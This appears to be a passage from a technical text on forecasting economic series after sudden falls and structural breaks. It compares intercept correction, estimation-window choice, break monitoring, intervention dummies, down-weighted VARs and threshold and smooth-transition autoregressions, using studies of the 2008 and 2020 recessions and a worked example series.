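| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

Correcting by the latest error improved the forecasts of both series one quarter ahead but neither two years ahead. Correcting by the average of four errors did better at every horizon, although it still made the price forecasts worse two or more years ahead. The corrections removed bias. Twelve quarters ahead, correcting by the latest error reduced the average error in prices from 5.5% to 0.5% but raised the standard deviation from 5.0% to 15.2%.

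The 2008 recession was a more abrupt test. Hendry and Mizon estimated an AR(1) for UK GDP growth on data from 1989 to 2007 and forecast one quarter ahead from the start of 2008. Differencing the model cut the root mean square error over the first five quarters from 0.122 to 0.062. In the calm years used for estimation, the differenced model was less accurate, with a typical error of 0.021 compared with 0.013 for the original model.

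Castle and colleagues compared more methods on the same recession. They estimated their models on data from 1958 to 2007 and made one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the first quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2011. The table shows the root mean square errors, in logarithms multiplied by 100. The vector autoregression (VAR) combines GDP growth with inflation and interest rates.

| Method | Annual growth | Quarterly growth |
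|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.65 | 3.18 |
| Autoregression, intercept-corrected | 0.98 | 2.20 |
| VAR | 2.04 | 3.31 |
| VAR, differenced after estimation | 1.14 | 2.17 |
| Smoothed device, two quarters | 1.35 | 2.20 |
| Smoothed device, four quarters | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| Naive forecast | 1.61 | 2.25 |

The intercept correction cut the autoregression's error by 40% for annual growth and 31% for quarterly growth. Without it, the autoregression did slightly worse than the naive forecast for annual growth and much worse for quarterly growth. Smoothing over four quarters was too slow for annual growth and gave a larger error than no correction. These forecasts used the GDP figures published in July 2011, so they avoided the data errors forecasters faced at the time. They also went only one quarter ahead, where the held correction does least harm by assuming the fall is permanent.

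In the same paper, correction made all four models less accurate at forecasting annual UK unemployment from 2009 to 2014. The VAR's error rose from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points. Output had fallen by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and the long-run relationship in the models still held. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, robust devices beat the uncorrected models. A forecaster in 2009 therefore could not tell which series to correct just from knowing that a recession had begun.

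### The 2008 recession as a template for 2020

A correction could follow the path of forecast errors in an earlier crisis, so the forecaster doesn't have to hold it constant or choose a rate of decay. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, tried this for US GDP. Each of their models relates quarterly GDP growth to one monthly indicator, such as industrial production or employment. They used each model to forecast from the third quarter of 2008, recorded its errors at each horizon, and added those errors to the same model's forecasts from the first quarter of 2020.

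The table shows their average estimates of annualized growth in that quarter, made using the monthly indicators up to March but no GDP figure for the quarter. The first official estimate was −4.8%.

| Monthly indicator | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Employment | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Credit spread | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| Stock market volatility | −0.3 | −4.7 |
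| Purchasing managers' index | 2.1 | −1.5 |
| Financial conditions | 3.0 | −0.9 |

The correction improved five of the six estimates and reduced the average miss from 5.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The exception was industrial production, which had given the best uncorrected estimate. For this indicator, the 2008 models' estimates for the first quarter had been too low, so the correction raised the 2020 estimate.

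The correction did less well after the first quarter. Foroni and colleagues also applied it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular US poll. It lowered the median forecast of GDP growth from 2.1% to −7.4% for the second quarter and from 2.0% to −4.1% for the third. GDP fell at an annual rate of about 30% in the second quarter and rebounded at a similar rate in the third. The correction therefore moved the second-quarter forecast in the right direction, though not nearly far enough, and the third-quarter forecast in the wrong direction.

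The correction also put the recovery too late. With industrial production as the indicator, virtually all the uncorrected models predicted that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level during 2021, while the corrected average stayed below that level until at least the end of 2022. US output had recovered by mid-2021. The errors from 2008 reflected a slow recovery as well as a deep recession, so adding them to the 2020 forecasts made the predicted recession deeper and the predicted recovery slower.

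The corrected forecasts were also much more similar to one another. A single common pattern explained 65% of the variation among the forecasts before correction and over 94% afterwards. Foroni and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method, but the forecasts had converged on a recovery that was far too slow.

### British unemployment in 2020

British unemployment in 2020 was a different kind of break. Output collapsed in the spring, but unemployment stayed low because the government's furlough scheme paid 80% of the wages of workers whom firms would otherwise have laid off. A model that linked unemployment to output therefore predicted a sharp rise in unemployment that didn't happen.

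Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, compared such a model with Cardt, an automatic method that adapts quickly to recent data. Cardt averages three simple forecasts: one from damped growth rates, one from an autoregression that switches from levels to changes when persistence is near 1, and one from a halved trend with an intercept correction. A final autoregression smooths the average. The table shows the absolute errors in percentage points for each month of 2020 from March.

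| Month forecast | One month ahead: econometric model | One month ahead: Cardt | Three months ahead: econometric model | Three months ahead: Cardt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| April | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| May | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.14 |
| June | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| July | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| August | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| September | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

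One month ahead, Cardt was more accurate than the econometric model until May but less accurate from June, when unemployment began to rise. Three months ahead, it was more accurate until July. From January to September, Cardt's average error was 0.13 points one month ahead, against 0.24 for the econometric model, and 0.37 against 0.81 three months ahead. In 2019, a calm year, the econometric model had smaller errors than Cardt, at 0.054 against 0.063 one month ahead and 0.081 against 0.111 three months ahead.

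The econometric model used actual output in the month being forecast, which no forecaster would have known. This would normally be an advantage, but in April it made the forecast worse. When Castle and colleagues replaced the actual figures with a forecast that missed the collapse, the one-month-ahead error fell from 0.82 to 0.25. A dummy variable for the lockdown also helped, but only once there were two months of data to estimate it.

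The comparison doesn't include a naive forecast, which would probably also have done well in the spring, when unemployment barely moved. A simple average of Cardt and the econometric model had errors of 0.17 and 0.45 at the two horizons. The average was rarely the best forecast in a given month, but it avoided the largest errors of either method.

### Telling an outlier from a shift or a new trend

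An intercept correction doesn't depend on what kind of break has happened, so it can go wrong at longer horizons. Castle, Doornik and Hendry's 2026 paper sets out a way to use the first few errors to identify the break, and applies it to British consumer prices, which began to rise much faster in 2021.

Their basic model is a trend line through the logarithm of the price level, with earlier changes of slope already included. After the first unusually large error, the forecaster adds an impulse indicator, a dummy variable that equals 1 in that month only. The indicator absorbs the error and leaves the old trend in place. The next error then gives a clue to the type of break:

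- If the first error was an outlier, the next forecast is about right.
- If the level has shifted, the next error is about the same size.
- If the trend has changed, the next error is larger.

The forecaster then tests whether a single step or a new trend can replace the separate indicators. If the indicators become insignificant once the step or trend is included, the simpler description is adequate.

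Prices were 0.7% above the forecast in April 2021 and well above it again in May. Adding a new trend from April made separate indicators for the two months unnecessary. Forecasts using this trend had a root mean square error of 0.15% for the months to September, smaller than the model's typical error of 0.20% in the earlier data. The trend failed in October 2021, and the next trend gave an error of 0.40% up to March 2022.

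Another break came in April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy and food prices. Two large errors were again enough to choose a new trend. The forecasts then ran up to 16 months ahead, through the peak of inflation and into its decline, with a root mean square error of 0.47%. Annual inflation fell partly because prices were being compared with the previous year's rapidly rising ones, but forecasting the fall still required getting the price level about right.

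Castle and colleagues made these forecasts after the event. They used a straight new trend for the October 2021 break and a gradually flattening one for the other breaks, and they dated the start of the October trend to August after inspecting a graph of the errors. A forecaster at the time might have chosen differently. Their simulations better show how fast the method can work in general. In 10,000 artificial series with 80 observations before the break, the first indicator was significant more than 90% of the time if the monthly trend changed by at least four times the typical shock. If the trend changed by twice the typical shock, it took two observations to reach that rate. When there was no break, adding a new trend made the forecasts slightly worse, especially after just one observation.

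The example series doesn't fit any of the three patterns. Compared with a constant forecast of 100, its errors in months 0 to 2 are −60, −54 and −48.6. These errors last too long for an outlier. They also shrink, whereas they would stay constant after a level shift and grow under a new trend away from the old level. The series does fit Eurostat's transitory change, which a forecaster could represent with an indicator that fades by a fixed percentage each month.

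A step down followed by a straight upward trend would fit almost as well at first. A line through the values for months 0 and 1, 40 and 46, reaches 52 in month 2, when the actual value is 51.4. By month 12 the line reaches 112, while the actual value is 83.1. If typical shocks are 2 points, the gap between the line and the true curve doesn't exceed two shocks, or 4 points, until month 5.

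## What should be done with data from before and during the fall?

An intercept correction changes the forecast but not the model's estimates. A forecaster can also change the data used to estimate the model. After a fall, this means deciding how much of the earlier data to keep and how to treat the months of the collapse, which are so extreme that they can dominate any model fitted to them.

### When old data still help

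Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all data from before a break is often a mistake. Old data bias the estimates towards conditions that no longer hold, but they also make the estimates less noisy. After a small break, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

The simplest case is a series that fluctuates around a mean with independent shocks of typical size $\sigma$. Suppose the mean shifts by $d$, with $n_1$ observations before the shift and $n_2$ after it. The average of the later observations is an unbiased estimate of the new mean, with variance $\sigma^2/n_2$. The average of all the observations has a smaller variance, $\sigma^2/(n_1+n_2)$, but it is biased by $d$ times the share of old observations. The full average is therefore more accurate if

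$$\left(\frac{n_1 d}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2} < \frac{\sigma^2}{n_2}$$

which simplifies to

$$d^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

With 60 observations before the break and 6 after it, the old data help only if the mean has moved by less than 0.43σ, which is 0.86 points if typical shocks are 2 points. A permanent fall from 100 to 40 is about 70 times that limit. Even with a single observation after the break, the limit is only about 2 points.

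The forecaster can also keep part of the old data. Suppose the mean shifts by half a typical shock, again with 60 observations before the break and 6 after. The mean squared error of the estimated mean is 0.222σ² with all the data, 0.167σ² with only the later data, and 0.139σ² with a sample that starts three months before the break. But next month's shock adds σ² to the forecast's mean squared error in every case, so the best window lowers the typical forecast error by only about 1% compared with using only the later data.

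Pesaran and Timmermann prove similar results for regressions. The best window includes more old data when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the series has become noisier since the break. They recommend at least two to three observations for each coefficient. With monthly data, that means at least four to six months for an AR(1) with a constant, but two to three years for a model with twelve separate seasonal averages.

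These results assume that the new mean applies in full from the first month, which isn't true of a slow recovery. In the example series, with 60 earlier months at 100, the average of all data up to month 5 is 95.7, and the average since the fall is 53.1. Neither is a good forecast for month 6, when the actual value is 68.1, or month 12, when it is 83.1. The old data are still useful because they show the normal seasonal pattern and the level to which the series may return.

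### Breaks too small to act on

Standard tests check for any change in the coefficients, even one too small to be worth acting on. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) develops a test of whether a break is large enough that using only the data after it improves the forecast. If the break date is known, the test statistic must exceed 7.00 at the 5% significance level, compared with 3.84 in a standard test.

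Usually the forecaster also has to estimate the date of the break, and may cut the data in the wrong place. The break must then be larger to justify discarding the old data. According to *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (Pick, 2017), it must be about three times the limit for a known date if it came early in the sample, and somewhat above that limit if it came late.

Boot and Pick applied their test and a standard one to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, using ten-year windows. With AR(1) models, the standard test indicated a break in 21.9% of the windows and their test in 10.2%. With six lags, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. Most of the breaks the standard test detected were therefore not worth modelling. For a time after the 2008–09 financial crisis, however, the two tests indicated about the same number of breaks.

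### Averaging over windows and discounting old data

A forecaster who doesn't trust an estimated break date can avoid using one. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) studies two ways of doing this. One is to estimate the same model on many windows, all ending with the latest observation, and average the forecasts. Recent observations then count more because they are in every window. The other is exponential down-weighting, which reduces an observation's weight by a fixed percentage for each period of age. With a discount of 5% a month, a ten-month-old observation has about 60% of the weight of the latest one.

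The table shows the mean squared forecast error for a series of 100 observations whose mean shifted ten observations before the end. Errors are in units of σ², so a forecaster who knew the new mean exactly would have an error of 1. The last column averages over every window from 5 to 100 observations.

| Size of shift | All 100 observations | Last 10 only | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|
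| None | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.2σ | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 0.4σ | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.75σ | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 1σ | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.51 |

Averaging forecasts from different estimation windows loses almost no accuracy if there was no break, and it removes part of the error if there was one. Using only the last ten observations is more accurate after a large shift, but this assumes that the forecaster knows when the shift happened. When Pesaran and Pick estimated the date in 10,000 simulated series, averaging was more accurate for shifts of up to 0.75σ, and the estimated post-break window was more accurate for a shift of 1σ. The accuracy of exponentially down-weighting older observations depends heavily on the discount. At 5%, it was more accurate than averaging after the larger shifts but less accurate after the smallest, and at 1% the reverse was true.

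They also forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock market indices up to November 2008. Averaging over windows reduced the typical error by 3% compared with using only the data after the last detected break, and the difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 indices. Compared with using all the data, it reduced the error by only 0.2%, and the difference was not significant for any index.

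All of these shifts are much smaller than the falls in 2020. Suppose the mean drops from 100 to 40, a fall equal to 30 typical shocks, and ten of the 100 observations come after the drop. The average of all the observations gives a forecast of 94. Averaging forecasts over different estimation windows lowers it to 82, and discounting older observations by 5% per period lowers it to 76, while the average of the last ten observations is about 40. A forecaster who knows that a collapse has happened shouldn't use methods designed for breaks that are hard to detect.

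### Monitoring for breaks

*Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) compares these methods with break monitoring, which tests for a break each time a new observation arrives. The forecaster keeps a running total of one-step forecast errors, scaled by their typical size. Chance errors tend to cancel, but errors of the same sign accumulate. The forecaster declares a break when the total crosses a boundary. The boundary must allow for the repeated testing, which would otherwise eventually produce false alarms.

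After an alarm, the forecaster keeps using the full-sample model for a few periods, until there are enough new observations to estimate a second model from them alone. The forecast is then a weighted average of the two models' forecasts, and the weight on the new model rises steadily to 100%. If the transition between models takes 20 periods, the new model has a weight of 48% after ten.

In their simulations, the constant of an AR(1) shifted shortly after forecasting began, and the forecasts ran for another 40 periods. The table shows root mean square errors relative to those of a model estimated on all the data, so values below 1 are improvements. Monitoring uses the 20-period transition, and the final column gives results for an average of forecasts made with discounts of 10%, 20% and 30%.

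| Shift, in typical shocks | Monitoring | Last 20 periods | Last 60 periods | Average over windows | 5% discount | 10–30% discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 2.8 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Monitoring never produced noticeably worse forecasts than ignoring the break, but it improved them the least after a moderate break. The methods that adapt fastest improved forecasts the most after the largest break and worsened them the most when there was no break.

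Eklund and colleagues then made one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 94 British and 97 US economic series. They found breaks in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the US ones. The table gives average errors relative to an AR(1) estimated on all the data, with monitoring and the rolling window both set to 40 quarters.

| Forecast period | Monitoring | Last 40 quarters | Average over windows | 5% discount | 10–30% discounts |
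|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| UK, 2000–mid-2008 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| US, 1975–mid-1986 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| US, mid-1986–1997 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.31 |

Averaging over windows did best or close to best in most periods. In the later British period, it was significantly better than the AR(1) on 22 series and significantly worse on one. But in the earliest US period, it was significantly worse on 12 series and significantly better on none. High discounts were risky, and one produced an error almost 16 times that of the AR(1) in a US case.

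The forecasts stop before the worst of the 2008 crisis, so they mostly cover moderate breaks. Monitoring for breaks helps little after a sudden collapse, because a fall 30 times the size of a typical shock is obvious in the month it happens. The difficulty is the lack of observations from after the fall.

### Evidence for keeping everything

Other evidence favours using the full record even shortly after a break. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, tested similar methods on US output and inflation, using the figures available at the time of each forecast. After the break in inflation in the early 1980s, the alternatives' errors were 7.5% to 52.9% larger than those of a model estimated on all the data. The full-record model also did well for output growth from late 2008 to early 2011, though its advantage was smaller.

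Hännikäinen's simulations tested forecasts for only the ten periods after the break, when a short window contains few useful observations. The full record did best in about half of the combinations tested, but the simulated changes in the constant moved the mean by less than one typical shock. When persistence jumped from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises the mean much more, a 5% discount usually gave smaller errors than the full record. These results are a reason not to overreact to a moderate break, but they provide little evidence about a collapse in travel.

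Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) prove in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* that if the coefficients drift smoothly, with no sudden break, the length of the best window should increase with the two-thirds power of the length of the record. With eight times as much data, the best window is four times as long. The rule doesn't give the length itself, which they estimate from the data.

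Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared a wider range of break models on 60 economic series and found that none was consistently best. Explicitly modelling breaks was important for many series, but simple rolling methods did well for many others.

### What to do with the crash months

Forecasters need to decide separately how to treat the months of the collapse, since even one of them can badly distort an AR(1)'s estimated persistence. Several methods prevent this, and they produce very different forecasts.

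A separate dummy for each crash month keeps that month from affecting the estimates, but the forecast still starts from the latest actual value. Setting those months to missing goes further, because the model forecasts as if the fall had never been observed. A step dummy, which stays at 1 from the fall onwards, treats the fall as a shift to a new level for as long as the forecaster leaves it on.

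Box and Tiao's intervention model, introduced in 1975, lets the effect change over time. For a fall that fades, it can take the form

$$y_t = \mu + \omega\,\delta^t + n_t \qquad \text{for } t \ge 0$$

where $\omega$ is the size of the initial effect, $\delta$ is the share that remains from one month to the next, and $n_t$ is the ordinary variation around this path. In the example series, $\omega$ is −60 and $\delta$ is 0.9. The ordinary variation can have its own persistence of 0.5, so small disturbances fade quickly while the large fall fades slowly.

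The table compares forecasts made in month 2, when the example series stands at 51.4. The mean of 100 and the persistence of 0.5 come from the calm years.

| Treatment of months 0 to 2 | Month 3 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dummies | 75.7 | 100.0 |
| Missing | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Step dummy, left on | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| Decaying effect, with δ = 0.9 | 56.3 | 83.1 |
| Actual | 56.3 | 83.1 |

The decaying effect is exactly right because it uses the true recovery speed and end level. The step dummy is reasonable one month ahead but misses the recovery. Separate dummies and missing values both keep the fall from distorting the estimates, but their forecasts return to normal far too soon.

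### Two interrupted series

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar tried most of these treatments on Australian visitor arrivals. Their intervention model combined the dummy for the whole disruption with a ramp (a straight-line rise) starting in October 2021. They compared it with treating the whole disruption as missing data, and with replacing each disrupted month with the average for that month in the three preceding years. They also averaged these forecasts with those from the ordinary ETS and ARIMA models.

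| Treatment | Forecast for 2021 | Forecast for 2022 | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step and ramp | Relatively good | Very poor | Much better |
| Missing | Pre-pandemic pattern | Pre-pandemic pattern | Much better, but intervals too narrow |
| Replaced by earlier averages | Pre-pandemic pattern | Pre-pandemic pattern | Similar to missing, with narrower intervals |
| Average of all the forecasts | Poor | Poor | Reasonably good |

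The 2022 forecast from the step and ramp failed because the model had only three months of data, October to December 2021, to estimate the slope of the recovery. It greatly overestimated the slope and projected it forward for a year. The 2023 forecast with missing values used the data up to the fall and only two later months, November and December 2022. Those two months were enough to lower the forecast but not to estimate its uncertainty.

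The second series was the Melbourne pedestrian counts, which covered six lockdowns of 5 to 111 days. In the weekly forecasts, an ARIMA model with a dummy for lockdown days did slightly better than one without, except around the first lockdown. Many people had begun staying at home before that lockdown started and were slow to return after it ended, so the official dates didn't match their behaviour well.

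A dummy was more likely to help here than with the border closure because the model could estimate a lockdown's effect from previous lockdowns. But using the dummy required the forecaster to know a week ahead which days would be locked down. Averaging the two ARIMA models' forecasts worked fairly well, again except around the first lockdown.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar judged the forecasts from graphs and gave no table of errors. They argue that a single accuracy score would be misleading, since some methods forecast what will happen and others what would have happened without the disruption. Averaging all the methods gave poor forecasts for 2021 and 2022 for the same reason. They recommend an intervention model when the disruption has a simple form, and an adaptive model such as ETS when its form or timing is unclear. Treating the disrupted period as missing suits a forecaster who only needs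 forecasts for after the disruption.

Modelling a break as a gradual transition instead of a fixed step doesn't necessarily improve short-range forecasts. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) compares the two on data for four world regions, where each observation is a set of shares that add up to one. Over 28 one-step forecasts from July 2020 to January 2021, the average error was 0.921 with the gradual transition, 0.932 with the fixed step and 1.209 with neither. Both reduced the error by almost a quarter, but the gradual transition described the range of likely outcomes better.

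### Vector autoregressions after March 2020

Economists who use vector autoregressions had the same problem in 2020, since a few extreme months can distort dozens of coefficients. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) left the crisis months out when estimating an eleven-variable model of the US economy and made no other changes. The model's forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but its later ones were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

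The excluded months still served as starting points for the forecasts. In the example series, excluding them amounts to using the old AR(1), which forecasts a recovery that is far too fast. The old coefficients probably did less harm to forecasts of US output because output rebounded quickly.

Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020*, kept the extreme months but gave them less weight. Their model multiplies the typical size of all shocks by a separate factor in each of March, April and May 2020. The factor then declines towards 1 at a rate estimated from the data. A month whose shocks are $s$ times their usual size gets a weight of $1/s^2$ in the estimates.

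Suppose the example series has 48 calm months with typical variation of 2 points around the mean. The fall is 30 times that size, so month 0 gets a weight of 1/900 and the estimated persistence stays at 0.5. In month 1 the model's error is 24 points, 12 times the usual size, so the weight is 1/144. The estimated persistence rises only to about 0.55, and the forecast for month 2 is about 70. Without down-weighting, the earlier estimate of about 0.86 gives a forecast of about 52, much closer to the actual 51.4.

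Down-weighting protects the estimates of how the series behaves in normal times, but it discards most of the evidence that this recovery is slow. It is therefore better suited to estimating coefficients for normal times than to forecasting the recovery.

Lenza and Primiceri conclude that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but is inappropriate for forecasting, because a model estimated without them vastly understates the uncertainty.

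In many models, one extreme month can also make the forecast ranges too wide for a long time afterwards, because the models let volatility vary but assume that it changes slowly. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens, 2024) therefore allows for outliers that last a single month in a model with lasting changes in volatility. The resulting model fitted the pandemic period best of those compared, and its forecasts for earlier data were at least as good as those from a conventional model with changing volatility.

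### Where the recovery ends

A decaying effect can describe a slow recovery well, but the forecaster has to know the level at which the recovery will end. The first few months contain almost no information about that level. The table compares the example series, which returns to 100, with one that recovers faster but stops at 80.

| Month | Towards 100, closing 10% of the gap a month | Towards 80, closing 15% of the gap a month |
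|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 2 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 55.4 |
| 6 | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| 12 | 83.1 | 74.3 |
| 24 | 95.2 | 79.2 |

The first month's rise is the speed of recovery multiplied by the distance to the end level. A rise of 6 points could be 10% of a 60-point gap, 15% of a 40-point gap or 30% of a 20-point gap. To tell these apart, the forecaster must measure how quickly the monthly rises are shrinking. If typical shocks are 2 points, the two paths in the table don't differ by more than 4 points, or two typical shocks, until month 7.

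When the curve is fitted to only the first three values, a small change in one of them can change the estimated end level a lot. The values 40, 46 and 51.4 imply an end level of 100. If the value in month 2 is one point lower, at 50.4, the implied end level is 62.5. If it is 52, the two rises are equal, so the curve is a straight line with no end level.

More data make the estimated end level more precise, but slowly. Suppose the forecaster estimates the starting point, speed and end level together, and each month's value includes independent noise of 2 points. The standard error of the estimated end level is about 40 points with data up to month 6 and about 8 points with data up to month 12. Even at month 12, an end level of 80 is only just outside the 95% range around 100.

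The forecaster can avoid this uncertainty by fixing the end level in advance, either at the old mean or by judgement. This makes the speed much easier to estimate, but the long-range forecast depends on the assumed level. If the series is heading for 80, a forecaster who fits the first two months and assumes an end level of 100 will be about 9 points too high in month 12 and 16 points too high in month 24.

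## Which non-linear models can describe a fast fall and a slow recovery?

A forecaster who adds a decaying effect to a linear model has to choose how fast the effect decays and the level it ends at, using only the few observations since the fall. A non-linear model can in principle provide both sooner, because it estimates from earlier data how the series behaves after deep falls. This only helps if the series responds differently to deep falls than to small dips, which a forecaster can't determine from a single fall and recovery.

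### Does the shape need a non-linear model?

An AR(1) with a persistence of 0.9 and a single shock of −60 reproduces the example series exactly, so a non-linear model isn't necessary. If large negative shocks are more common than large positive ones, the same linear model will produce many sudden falls with slow recoveries and hardly any sudden rises.

In a linear model, the response to a shock is proportional to the shock's size and, as Potter points out in *Nonlinear Time Series Modelling* (1999), can't depend on the recent history of the series. A 1% shock has the same effect whether growth last period was 8% or −8%. A non-linear model is therefore needed only if falls and rises behave differently. A difference in persistence changes the forecast itself, while a difference only in the size and frequency of shocks mainly changes the risks around the forecast.

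US unemployment shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. It behaves like the example series turned upside down, jumping in recessions and drifting back afterwards. In *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019) found that between 1948 and February 2020 unemployment rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points a year in bad times and fell by 0.9 points a year in good times. For each extra point of increase, the following decrease was 1.12 points larger, with a standard error of 0.33, but the size of a decrease did not predict the size of the next increase.

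That is strong evidence against symmetric fluctuations, but an AR(1) with occasional large shocks in one direction would produce the same pattern. It recovers about 60 points after a shock of −60 and about 20 after a shock of −20, and neither recovery helps predict the next shock.

Formal tests also give mixed results. In *Modelling asymmetries and moving equilibria in unemployment rates*, Skalin and Teräsvirta (2000) used quarterly unemployment in 11 countries to test linearity against a non-linear model that allows fast rises and slow falls. They could not reject linearity for the United States, Canada, Japan or Norway. They rejected it for the other seven, but obtained a usable non-linear model for only five: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and West Germany. For Austria, Canada, Italy, Japan and Norway, they used models in which the average level or the seasonal pattern changes gradually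 over time, which is closer to a slow location shift than to asymmetry.

A series may be non-linear even if a test fails to reject linearity, especially when the record contains few recessions. Some evidence suggests that the persistence of shocks changes over the business cycle. Franses (1995), in *Quarterly US Unemployment*, found that shocks to US unemployment during expansions seem to fade, unlike those in recessions. Potter cites work by Beaudry and Koop in which negative shocks to US output are less persistent in recessions than in expansions.

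### Threshold models

Guan, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting tourism growth with State-Dependent Models*, write a general non-linear autoregression by letting each coefficient depend on the recent past, $x_{t-1}$:

$$y_t = \phi_0(x_{t-1}) + \phi_1(x_{t-1})\,y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_k(x_{t-1})\,y_{t-k} + e_t$$

The threshold autoregression, which Howell Tong introduced, is the simplest case. The coefficients take one set of values when an earlier observation is below a threshold and another set when it is above. The earlier example, in which small dips fade faster than deep falls, can be written as

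$$y_t - 100 = \phi_t\,(y_{t-1}-100) + e_t, \qquad \phi_t = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } y_{t-1} \ge 90 \\ 0.9 & \text{if } y_{t-1} < 90 \end{cases}$$

The table shows the remaining gap from 100 after a small dip and after a collapse, under this model and two linear ones.

| Month | Dip of 8: linear, 0.5 | Linear, 0.9 | Threshold | Fall of 60: linear, 0.5 | Linear, 0.9 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
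| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 24 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

If small dips fade quickly and collapses fade slowly, each linear model fits only one of them, while the threshold model fits both. The recovery it predicts also speeds up at the end, because the gap halves every month after the series crosses 90 in month 18.

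To estimate such a model, the analyst sorts the observations by the value that decides the regime, tries each possible threshold, fits a separate regression on either side, and keeps the threshold with the smallest sum of squared errors. Potter points out that the data contain no information about where the threshold lies between two neighbouring observations in the sorted list.

After a collapse, that gap can be very wide. Suppose the calm months all lay between 95 and 105, and the forecaster estimates the model in month 6 of the example series, with a dummy for the fall. Every month-to-month change in the slow regime started from 64.6 or lower, so any threshold between 64.6 and 95 fits equally well. A threshold of 90 gives a forecast of 83.1 for month 12, which is exactly right, but a threshold of 66 gives 99.5 because the forecast series has already returned to the fast regime by then.

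Potter cites a result by Dacco and Satchell that shows this more generally. Even if the non-linear model is true and the forecaster knows everything about it except the threshold, its forecasts can be worse than a linear model's if the forecaster puts the latest month in the wrong regime.

### Smooth transitions

The switch in a threshold model is abrupt. If the first estimate for a month is 89 and the agency later revises it to 91, the forecast for the next month jumps from 90.1 to 95.5. A smooth transition autoregression (STAR) replaces the switch with a weight that moves gradually from 0 to 1. In the logistic version, LSTAR, the weight is

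$$G(y_{t-1}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\gamma\,(y_{t-1}-c)\right)}$$

Here $c$ is the midpoint of the transition and $\gamma$ sets how abrupt it is. The persistence in the two-regime example becomes $0.9 - 0.4\,G(y_{t-1})$. With $c = 90$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, persistence is 0.90 when the series is at 40, 0.70 at 90 and 0.50 at 100. The revision from 89 to 91 now moves the forecast only from 91.8 to 94.1. A very large $\gamma$ turns the model back into a threshold model, and a $\gamma$ near zero leaves a single regime.

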